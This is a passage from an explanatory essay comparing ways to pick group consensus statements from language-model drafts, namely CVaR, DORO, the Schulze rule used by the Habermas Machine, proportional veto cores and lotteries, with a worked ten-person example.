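Another way to soften the minimum is to imagine an adversary who weights the participants to make a statement's average approval as low as possible, but cannot give any one person more than a fixed share of the weight. With ten people and a limit of one half, the adversary gives half the weight to each of the two people who approve least, so the score is the average of their approvals.

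Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is an average over the worst cases. In finance, the cases are the possible outcomes of an investment. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) explains why such measures also apply to groups of people. Members of a population replace possible states of the world, and dislike of risk becomes dislike of inequality. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) gives CVaR, which it calls average value-at-risk, as one possible objective for a social planner. The paper requires the planner's score to depend only on how welfare is distributed, not on who receives it.

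### From the minimum to the mean

Let $q$ be the fraction of participants in the tail, so that the tail covers $m=qn$ people. If $m$ is a whole number, CVaR is the average of the $m$ lowest approvals. Otherwise the next person counts in part:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X)=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor m\rfloor}u_{(i)}(X)+(m-\lfloor m\rfloor)\,u_{(\lfloor m\rfloor+1)}(X)\right)$$

With five people and a fraction of 0.3, for example, the tail covers $m = 1.5$ people, so the lowest approval has a weight of two thirds and the second lowest a weight of one third. CVaR equals the minimum approval if the tail covers one person or less, and the mean if it covers everybody.

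| Fraction | A (compromise) | B (majority's view) | C (vague) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the minimum) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | C |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.33 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.363 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.367 | B |
| 1 (the mean) | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.370 | B |

In this example, the compromise wins for every fraction between 0.14 and 0.82, so the designer does not have to choose the fraction very precisely.

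A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev gives the same score without sorting anybody:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(X)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{qn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ \eta-u_i(X)\bigr)\right\}$$

Raising the threshold $\eta$ increases the first term, but each participant below the threshold adds a penalty proportional to their shortfall. For statement A at a fraction of 0.2, the best threshold is 0.60. Only P10 falls below it, by 0.58, and subtracting half of that shortfall leaves 0.31. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would add 0.20 to the first term but 0.30 to the penalties, because P8, P9 and P10 would each fall another 0.20 short.

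For 16 finished drafts, sorting is just as easy. The formula is more useful for training a model, because a program can adjust the threshold and the model together in small steps. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* and prove that their method converges under certain assumptions.

### How much one person can change

When the least approving fraction $q$ of a group of $n$ covers at least one person, nobody's weight, and therefore nobody's influence, can exceed $1/(qn)$. A person's influence reaches this limit when everyone else's approval is 1. With $q = 0.2$, the limit is 0.5 in a group of ten, 0.05 in a group of 100 and 0.005 in a group of 1,000. In a group of five, the same fraction covers only one person, so the rule is the plain minimum and the limit is 1. A system for groups as small as DeepMind's would need a larger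 fraction, such as 0.4, to lower this limit.

In the running example, P10's influence on A at a fraction of 0.2 is 0.30, half its influence under the minimum rule. P10 cannot make B win, because P8 and P9 keep B's score at or below 0.20 and A's score never falls below 0.30. P10 can make C win, but only if P10's approval of C exceeds its approval of A by more than 0.20.

An error in the level of P10's scores matters less than it does for the soft-min. If a reward model put all of P10's approvals one point too low, every statement's score would fall by 0.50 and A would still win. But the same error for P1, a satisfied member of the majority, would make B win, because P1 and P10 would fill both places in the tail and P8 and P9 would no longer count. With a fraction of 0.4, the tail would include all four and A would win again.

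The limit on a person's influence depends on approvals staying between 0 and 1, because CVaR caps the person's weight but not the size of the change it multiplies. Suppose a system applied CVaR to log-likelihoods, which Blair and Larson use for the minimum, and one unlikely phrase lowered a participant's total by 12.6. If that participant was already in a tail of two, the group score would fall by 6.3. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut off reward scores below −10 and above 10 to limit the effect of rare outliers in *DARC*, a method for choosing between a language model's responses when raters disagree.

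Several careless people are a bigger problem. If 10% of participants are careless and all have very low predicted approvals, they make up half of the tail when the fraction is 0.2 and all of it when the fraction is 0.1. A larger group does not help, because the number of careless people grows with it.

### What a dissenter gives up

CVaR counts everyone in the tail equally, so other people's gains can offset one person's large loss. Suppose 1,000 residents are choosing a statement with the fraction set to 0.2, and the resident who cannot walk to the clinic has an approval of 0.30 for one draft and 0 for another. If each of the other 199 people in the tail has an approval 0.002 higher for the second draft, the second draft scores higher. Under the minimum objective it could not, because its score would be the resident's approval of 0.

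*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions a strict version of the Pigou-Dalton condition, in which a transfer to a worse-off person must raise the score. CVaR meets only the weaker version, in which the transfer must not lower it. If 0.20 of approval moves from P8 to P10 on statement A, the score at a fraction of 0.3 stays at 0.407, since both people are in the tail before and after. The same transfer would raise the soft-min score.

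A wider tail further reduces the influence of a single objection. At a fraction of 0.3, A wins even if P10's approval of C rises to 1, because P8's and P9's approvals keep C's score at or below 0.40.

Losses to people above the tail don't change the score either, as long as those people stay above it. At a fraction of 0.2, the seven majority members' approval of A could drop from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing A's score. A tiny gain for somebody in the tail can therefore outweigh any such loss.

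Still, CVaR counts a lone dissenter's score, whereas the trimmed minimum ignores it. Suppose the language model had also written statement E, which adds an exemption for disabled residents to the compromise. Approval of E is 0.60 for P10, the disabled resident, 0.55 for P8 and P9, and 0.75 for each majority member. At a fraction of 0.2, E scores 0.55, well above A's 0.31. A trimmed minimum that drops each statement's lowest score gives A 0.60 and E 0.55, so it selects A, which lacks the exemption.

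### Outliers in the worst fraction of training data

The clearest evidence of what outliers do to CVaR comes from machine learning. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO* (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), studied models that have to work well for every group in a population, even though the groups are unlabelled. CVaR suits this task because the average loss over the worst fraction $q$ of the data is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least $q$ of the data. Reducing CVaR therefore lowers the bound for every such group.

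In practice, training on the worst fraction often did badly. Zhai and colleagues first tried it on COMPAS, a dataset with 5,049 training examples for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR training was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training.

To test whether outliers were responsible, they trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, CVaR training was accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but CVaR training got much worse and became unstable again. As in the HIV experiment with shuffled labels, mislabeled examples have large losses and so end up in the worst fraction.

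(The deletion test cannot show that all 1,000 examples were faulty, since some may have been correct but hard to predict. The flipped labels are better evidence, because there the researchers knew which kind of error they had added.)

DORO's remedy is to discard the most extreme examples before taking the CVaR of the rest. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of examples and compute the model's loss on each.
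2. Set aside a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, those with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR of the remaining losses, using the threshold formula.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that number.

An example that the program sets aside in one step can count in a later one if the model has improved on it or if the new batch contains worse examples.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS and two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments-Wilds has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

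| Training method | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | Comments: average | Comments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR after discarding | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |

Plain CVaR helped the worst group only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy by 12 points. Discarding some examples before applying CVaR regained most of those points and further improved the worst group's accuracy. The gains on COMPAS were tiny, and on the comments dataset the confidence intervals for the worst group overlapped.

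These results also relied on group labels, which a real system might lack. The researchers used the labels to choose the settings and the final model by accuracy on the worst group. When they instead chose the final CelebA model by average accuracy, CVaR with discarding reached 45.4% on the worst group, no better than ordinary training at 45.8%. Choosing by the lowest CVaR did worse, at 39.8%. The method therefore did not reliably protect minorities without some knowledge of who they were.

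### How much to discard

On CelebA, the best share to discard was 0.5%, or two photographs in a batch of 400. With larger shares, the worst group's accuracy first stopped improving and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suspect that 0.5% is close to the true error rate in the data. Another reason may be that the smallest group, blond men, makes up only 0.85% of the photographs, so discarding much more than 0.5% could remove a good part of the group the method is supposed to help.

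No method that uses only the data can avoid this problem. Zhai and colleagues prove this by comparing two models, one with no loss on most examples and a large loss on a few, and the other with a moderate loss on all of them. The second model is better if the few examples are genuine, and the first is better if they are errors, but the data are the same in both cases.

The same choice can arise with participants. Suppose nine people approve of statement X at 1 and the tenth at 0, while all ten approve of statement Y at 0.75. At a fraction of 0.2, X scores 0.50 if the tenth person is sincere, so Y is better by 0.25. If that person is careless and should not count, X scores 1 and is better by 0.25. A rule that uses only the scores has to choose the same statement in both cases, so in one of them it will choose a statement that is worse by 0.25.

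A group-statement system could still use the same remedy by dropping the lowest approval of each statement and averaging the next two. Compared with a trimmed minimum, this gives some protection if the designer has dropped too few scores. Suppose P9 and P10 are both careless, and P9's predicted approvals are 0.05 for A and B and 0.15 for C. A trimmed minimum that drops one score now picks C. Dropping one score and averaging the next two gives 0.325 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.275 for C, so A wins.

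Discarding the lowest score can harm a lone dissenter. With statement E available again and P9 attentive, dropping the lowest score and averaging the next two gives A 0.60 and E 0.575. A wins, although E has the higher mean and is acceptable to everybody. Choosing A over E lowers the resident's approval from 0.60 to 0.02 and raises that of the other nine by 0.05 each. CVaR without the discard would have picked E.

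Dropping three scores before averaging would also leave P8 and P9 without protection, as it does under the trimmed minimum.

(One criticism of DORO matters less here. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that its training algorithm has no guarantee of converging, and that its way of filtering can fail even at estimating a simple average from contaminated data. A program that chooses between 16 finished drafts can compute every score exactly, so it has nothing to converge to. The weakness of the filter remains, since it still judges people only by how low their scores are.)

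The evidence from DORO also applies only partly to group statements. A model is trained on the same bad examples repeatedly (between 5 and 300 times in these experiments) and can adjust to fit them, while a group-statement system chooses once from a short list. Outliers may therefore do less harm to the choice of statement, but each one has more weight because the groups are far smaller than a training set.

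### Tails of people and tails of responses

Most recent work on CVaR and language models applies CVaR to responses rather than participants. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to score the responses a model might give to one prompt, then train the model to improve the worst fraction, with the aim of preventing rare but very harmful answers. If a system writes 16 drafts for a group, this kind of CVaR averages the scores of the worst drafts, whereas CVaR over participants averages the approval of the people who like a particular draft least. A model could have no bad responses by the first measure even if the same tenth of the population dislikes everything it writes.

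In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) look at the worst results across prompts. They use human ratings to decide which of a model's responses are safe enough to show, so that the CVaR of harm stays below a chosen limit. In their example dataset, up to ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and a comment can be scored by averaging their judgements. If one person in ten finds a comment toxic, it scores 0.1 and will probably not be in the tail, whereas a tail over the ten people would consist of that one person.

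Zou and colleagues come closest to applying CVaR to people. They describe a rule that averages the lowest fraction of each response's satisfaction scores, which can come from different raters, and picks the response with the highest average. They list this rule as a baseline, but their two main results tables omit it. Their own method uses the soft-min formula, and the CVaR they report is again over prompts, after averaging the raters' scores.

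One of their examples shows how that averaging can hide low scores. The question was whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates the rights of the American people. Five raters scored a forceful answer 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4 out of ten, and a calmer one 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. A tail over prompts counts the forceful answer as a 5, its average. CVaR over the raters at a fraction of 0.4 averages the two lowest scores, which gives the forceful answer 2.5 and the calmer one 6.5.

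No study seems to have chosen group statements by CVaR over participants and then asked those participants to rate them. A test would need a fraction suited to the size of its groups. Zou and colleagues use 10% for their tail over prompts, but 10% of five raters is less than one person, so the rule would reduce to the minimum.

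## Vetoes in proportion to numbers: the Habermas Machine and the proportional veto core

CVaR and the soft-min both depend on identifying whose approval is lowest, which a reward model trained on pairs of statements may get wrong. A voting rule avoids this problem because it uses only each person's ranking of the statements. Adding 0.50 to all of P10's scores doesn't change P10's ranking, so the result stays the same.

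DeepMind switched from scores to votes in the Habermas Machine. Its language model writes 16 candidate statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The machine repeats this until it has four winners, which the members rank themselves. They then write critiques of the top-ranked statement, the language model drafts revised statements, and the members vote again. The machine uses the same voting rule throughout. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) identify it as the Schulze rule and argue that it is a poor way to find common ground.

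### The Schulze rule

The rule compares statements two at a time and counts how many people prefer each one. If one statement beats every other, it wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because the majorities form a circle. Suppose seven of ten people prefer X to Y, seven prefer Y to Z, and six prefer Z to X. The rule then compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of seven, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of six, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y, because its direct victory over Y has a strength of seven and the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of six. X therefore wins.

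Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this kind so that very similar statements would not split the vote. A language model often writes the same thing several times in slightly different words. If it wrote seven near-copies of statement B, each of B's seven supporters could rank a different one first, and A would win a count of first choices with two votes. Under the Schulze rule, exact copies of B do not hurt B.

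The running example gives these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P7 | B | A | C |
| P8 and P9 | A | C | B |
| P10 | C | B | A |

B beats A by 8 to 2 and C by 7 to 3. P10 has lost the veto, since B would win whatever ranking P10 gave. P8 and P9 have also lost their protection. B would still win if their approval of it fell from 0.20 to zero, or if the majority's preference for B over A became very slight.

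### Minority views in the Habermas Machine's statements

A majoritarian voting rule need not produce majoritarian statements, because the model generates each statement from everybody's opinions. Tessler and colleagues tested this in the rounds where group members initially disagreed, which were about 77% of the 1,047 rounds in their main experiments. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into numbers, to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They treated each group statement as a weighted mixture of the majority's and the minority's opinions.

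The minority made up 29% of the members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. The rule did not change, so the increase probably came from the model's redrafting.

Members' own views moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

The weights are rough, because where an opinion fell on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own position, and because a statement can mention a minority's concern without satisfying it. They are also averages, so some groups' statements could have ignored the minority entirely.

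Unlike the scoring formulas, critiques let the resident who cannot walk to the clinic explain what is wrong with the winning statement. The model could respond with statement E, the compromise with an exemption for disabled residents. But E still has to win the second vote, and with the approvals assumed earlier, it loses to B by 7 to 3 and to A by 9 to 1.

### A veto for every coalition

Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for minorities that holds in every group, not just on average. They propose the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets each coalition veto a share of the statements that matches the coalition's share of the group, so 30% of participants can rule out roughly the 30% of statements they like least.

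For a language model that could write endless statements, a share of the alternatives needs a definition. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over statements, such as how often the model writes each one, and let $\mu_D(S)$ be the total probability of a set of statements $S$. A coalition $T$ of the $n$ participants blocks statement $X$ if every member prefers every statement in $S$ to $X$ and

$$\mu_D(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon$$

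The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. Moulin's original version has a finite list of equally weighted alternatives and $\epsilon=0$.

The slack $\epsilon$ reduces every coalition's share by the same amount. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a coalition of 30% has the blocking power of 20%, and a single person in a group of ten has none. Some slack is necessary because the core can be empty without it. If there is always another statement that everybody likes better, the whole group blocks every statement. With a positive $\epsilon$, the statements in the core have a combined probability of at least $\epsilon$.

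The critical $\epsilon$ of a statement is the smallest slack at which nobody can block it. Zero is best.

Chooi and colleagues illustrate how the proportional veto core differs from the Schulze rule with an example in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The participants see the neutral statements as interchangeable, but a slight majority prefers the insult. The insult beats every neutral statement and wins under the Schulze rule, which treats the 99 neutral statements much like a single one. Under the proportional veto core, any coalition of more than 1% of the participants can block the insult if its members prefer the other 99% of statements. The majority cannot block the neutral statements, because it prefers only 1% of the statements to them.

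The core also handles careless participants better than the rules that count low scores, because a coalition can block a statement only if its members all prefer the same large set of statements to it. Ten people who share an objection often agree in this way, whereas ten careless people with unrelated predicted rankings rarely do. Each careless person still has a small individual veto, and careless people who submit similar paragraphs from one chatbot could look like a coalition.

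### How the mix of drafts changes the winner

The table applies the core to the running example with four mixes of drafts. Drafts of the same type count as copies, which everybody ranks together.

| Share of drafts: A / B / C | Critical $\epsilon$: A / B / C | In the core at $\epsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.13 / 0 / 0.37 | B |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 0 / 0.10 / 0.35 | A |
| 5% / 10% / 85% | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0 | C |
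| 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.50 / 0 / 0.60 | B |

With equal shares, P8 and P9 cannot block B. They prefer A and C to B, and those two make up 67% of the drafts, but two people in ten can block a draft only if they prefer more than 80% of the drafts to it. The eight people who prefer B to A need more than 20%, so they can block A because B makes up 33%.

If the model writes B only 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and C, the result reverses, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A and C now make up 90% of the drafts, so P8 and P9 can block B, while B is too rare for its supporters to block A.

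The third mix could come from a model that usually hedges. B and C make up 95% of the drafts, so P10 alone can block A, and the vague statement wins. Without P10, A would be the only statement in the core. One careless person can therefore still decide the result when the model rarely writes the compromise.

Whoever writes the model's prompt can therefore influence who has a veto. If a council asked for drafts that support its plan and this raised B's share above 20%, P8 and P9 could no longer block B. The Schulze rule resists this kind of manipulation because extra copies of a statement don't help that statement win.

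Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the participants. They suggest using either a base model (one trained only to predict text), since such models seem more politically moderate, or a model trained specifically to be neutral. Another option is to draw a participant at random and have the model write a statement from that person's point of view.

This last method can remove the minority's protection, even though it sounds fair. In the running example, a model that wrote each participant's favourite statement would produce the fourth mix, and B would win. Chooi and colleagues prove something similar for a distribution in which each statement's probability is proportional to the participants' total utility from it. If slightly more than half of the participants get all their utility from one statement, that statement is the only one in the core.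 Real supporters of B would express themselves in different ways, which could leave more room for a compromise.

### Finding a statement in the core

Checking every coalition would be impractical, but Chooi and colleagues give a simple procedure that avoids it:

1. Have the model write a number $\tau$ of statements.
2. Draw a participant at random and ask which of the remaining statements they like least.
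3. Remove that statement, and repeat until one is left.

To find a statement in the core with probability at least $1-\delta$, they set

$$\tau=\frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{32}{\epsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{32}{\epsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, so larger groups don't require more questions. But for a slack of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the model has to write about 10,800 statements, and the procedure asks almost as many questions. No method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the required number of statements always grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

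Writing a statement in the core is much easier than recognising one. With the same slack, a set of 30 drafts has a 95% chance of including a statement in the core.

Participants can't realistically pick their least favourite of 10,800 statements. They could compare two statements at a time instead, but that would take about 58 million comparisons. A real system would have to predict most of the answers, so the reward model's errors could again affect the result. If the model wrongly predicts a participant's preferences from their paragraph, the system would cast that person's vetoes against the wrong statements.

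Suppose, for example, that the model writes 20 drafts, of which nine are like A, nine like C and two like B. The majority members remove copies of C, and P8 and P9 remove copies of B. P10 removes copies of A, but would have to be drawn many times to remove them all. B survives only if P8 and P9 are drawn fewer than twice between them in the 19 random draws, so A wins about 92% of the time.

### Simulated tests of the veto core

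Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics with simulated voters. For each test, they took 100 adult personas from an existing dataset. A language model, gpt-5-mini, wrote a statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements on each persona's behalf. Each voting rule was given only 20 of the voters' rankings of 20 of the statements. They then measured the critical $\epsilon$ of the rule's choice against all 100 voters and all 100 statements, and repeated this 40 times per topic.

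The veto rule in these tests was veto by consumption, in which all voters eat away at their least favourite statements at the same speed. Borda gives a statement more points the higher each voter ranks it, and plurality counts first choices. The table shows the average critical $\epsilon$.

| Topic | Veto by consumption | Borda | Schulze | Plurality | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
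| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

The veto rule did best on every topic, even though it was given only a fifth of the voters and statements. The Schulze rule's figures are mostly about ten times higher, but still tiny. Even on abortion, reducing every coalition's share by about one percentage point would be enough, on average, to prevent the Schulze rule's choice from being blocked. In these simulations, the choices of the Habermas Machine's rule were seldom far from the core. The argument against it depends on exceptional situations, such as the 99 neutral statements and the insult.

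Random choice also scored about 0.01 on every topic except abortion, so most of the statements were hard to block in any case. (The rules came out in the same order on data from real elections.)

Chooi and colleagues also asked GPT to write a common-ground statement itself. This worked well with a mixed population. On abortion, the average critical $\epsilon$ was 0.0103 when GPT had only the topic and 0.0030 when it also had descriptions of the 20 voters. With only conservative personas as voters, the figures rose to 0.2775 and 0.1065, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013. A model that writes the statement itself may therefore represent an unusual group poorly, and a vote can correct this.

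The tests with generated statements used language models, not people, to write and rank the statements, so the results don't show whether a real minority would accept a statement from the core.

### Vetoes that depend on approval

A ranking doesn't show whether people find a statement acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which almost everybody approves of almost every option, but nobody approves of the only option in the proportional veto core.

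They study the slightly different question of which options a society should consent to, so their rules can accept several options or none. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. A coalition can block an option only if none of its members finds it acceptable.

Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, also measures a coalition against the option's supporters instead of the whole group. If $s(X)$ people approve of option $X$, a coalition $T$ that disapproves of $X$ and prefers the set $S$ to it can block $X$ when

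$$\frac{|T|}{s(X)}>1-\mu(S)$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of the options in $S$. When more people disapprove than approve, the left side can exceed 1, and they can block the option without agreeing on anything better. Every accepted option therefore has the approval of at least half the group. A small coalition of $t$ people has a guaranteed veto over a share $t/(n-t)$ of the options, only slightly more than the ordinary $t/n$.

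In the running example, if a score of 0.5 or more counts as approval, nine people approve of A, seven of B and nobody of C. With one copy of each statement, the rule accepts A and B and rejects C. The seven majority members can no longer help block A, because they approve of it. If five of 20 drafts (25%) were copies of B, P8 and P9 could block B under the approval-weighted rule but not under the ordinary core, because two is more than 25% of B's seven supporters but less than 25% of all ten people.

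Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people had ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 cases, accepting every answer with majority approval let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a proportional veto without approval weighting let through an answer that fewer than half approved of. The approval-weighted rule avoids both failures by design.

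This rule also prevents some dilution of vetoes. Under the ordinary version, new participants who disapprove of a blocked statement can unintentionally unblock it, because they make the blocking coalition a smaller share of the group. The approval-weighted rule counts only the statement's supporters in the denominator, so only newcomers who support the statement weaken the block.

The drawback is that the system needs each person's threshold for approving a statement. These thresholds need not be comparable between people, but a reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons does not learn them.

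### Counting last places

Another way to use a veto is to choose the statement that the fewest people rank last. This is the veto scoring rule, which gives a statement one point from each person who does not rank it last. In the running example, one person ranks A last, two rank B last and seven rank C last, so A, the compromise, wins. P10 can add only one last place to any statement.

The veto scoring rule has a link to the minimum objective. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, ask which points a voting rule should give for each rank if it sees only rankings but wants to maximise some average of people's hidden utilities. They use the power means, with an exponent $p$ equal to $1-\alpha$ in the notation of the isoelastic family. For a large group, the best number of points for rank $k$ is

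$$s_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_{(k)}^{\,p}-1}{p}\right]$$

where $U_{(k)}$ is the utility that a person gets from their $k$-th choice. For $p=0$, the logarithm of $U_{(k)}$ replaces the fraction.

As $p$ falls towards minus infinity and the power mean approaches the minimum, a statement's score comes to depend only on how many people rank it last. Suppose everybody's first, second and third choices are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At $p=-5$, with scores rescaled to give the first choice 1 point and the last 0, the second choice gets about 0.9997. Armstrong and Mattei separately prove that the veto scoring rule is the best of these rules for the exact minimum, on average and as the number of voters grows.

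The result needs strong assumptions. Voters' utilities must be independent draws from the same distribution, and no voter can be indifferent between two statements. The veto result also requires each voter's utilities for different statements to be independent. The limit as $p$ falls holds if utilities have a floor above zero and a fixed ceiling, but it fails if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because they can then come arbitrarily close to zero.

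Groups that need a consensus statement do not fit these assumptions well. If opinions were independent, P8 and P9 would agree only by chance, and there would be no majority or minority. Armstrong and Mattei simulated voters with related preferences by placing them and the alternatives in a common space. The best points then often differed a lot from those given by the formula.

The rule also needs more people than statements. Five people can rank at most five of 16 statements last, so at least 11 statements tie for first place. Even with a thousand participants, if everybody ranked the same statement last, all the others would tie.

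### A lottery over statements

A group could also draw its statement at random, with probabilities that give every coalition a fair chance. Blair and Larson propose such a lottery alongside their egalitarian search, which writes a single statement. They choose the probabilities that maximise the product of the participants' expected utilities. They measure a participant's utility by the probability that the participant's model assigns to the whole statement, but the method works with any positive score.

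In the running example, the lottery picks A with a probability of about 55% and B with about 45%, and it never picks C. Expected approval is 0.87 for the majority members, 0.42 for P8 and P9, and 0.03 for P10.

This lottery lies in the ex-ante core, which means that no coalition has a good reason to reject it before the draw. A lottery $p$ fails this test if a coalition $T$ can find another lottery $p'$ such that

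$$\frac{|T|}{n}\,U_i(p')\ge U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in T$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. Here $U_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility. P8 and P9, for example, could choose A with certainty for an approval of 0.60, but as 20% of the group they can claim only a fifth of that, or 0.12, which is less than the 0.42 they already expect.

Blair and Larson checked their lottery's guarantee with artificial agents and a tree of 81 possible token sequences. No coalition could improve on the lottery, however polarised the agents were. Coalitions could improve on a uniform lottery and on always choosing the sequence with the highest total utility. A realistic test would be much harder, because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. Drawing from a short list of finished drafts would avoid this growth, but the guarantee would then cover only those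 drafts.

The guarantee also holds only before the draw. Nearly half the time the group would publish B, and having had a fair chance of A would not make P8 and P9 any happier with it. A lottery is easier to defend for a group that writes many statements, because members who lose one draw can win another.

### One objection in a thousand

All these methods tie a person's power to their share of the group. If P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic, the proportional veto core lets them block roughly the tenth of the drafts they like least in a group of ten, but only the thousandth they like least in a town of 1,000. The approval-weighted version raises that thousandth to one in 999. The veto scoring rule counts the resident's last-place ranking as one among 1,000, and the lottery guarantees them an expected approval of at least a thousandth of what their favourite statement would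 give them.

This is why one careless participant can do little harm in a large group. But the resident has no more power than someone who only dislikes the wording, because a ranking doesn't show how serious an objection is. The lottery does use approvals but, like any rule based on the product, ignores their overall level.

Neighbours who share the objection can combine their vetoes, and 150 of them could block about 15% of the drafts. Whether that is enough depends on how often the model writes the harmful statement. If 60% of its drafts would close the street without an exemption, blocking them all would take more than 600 of the 1,000 residents.
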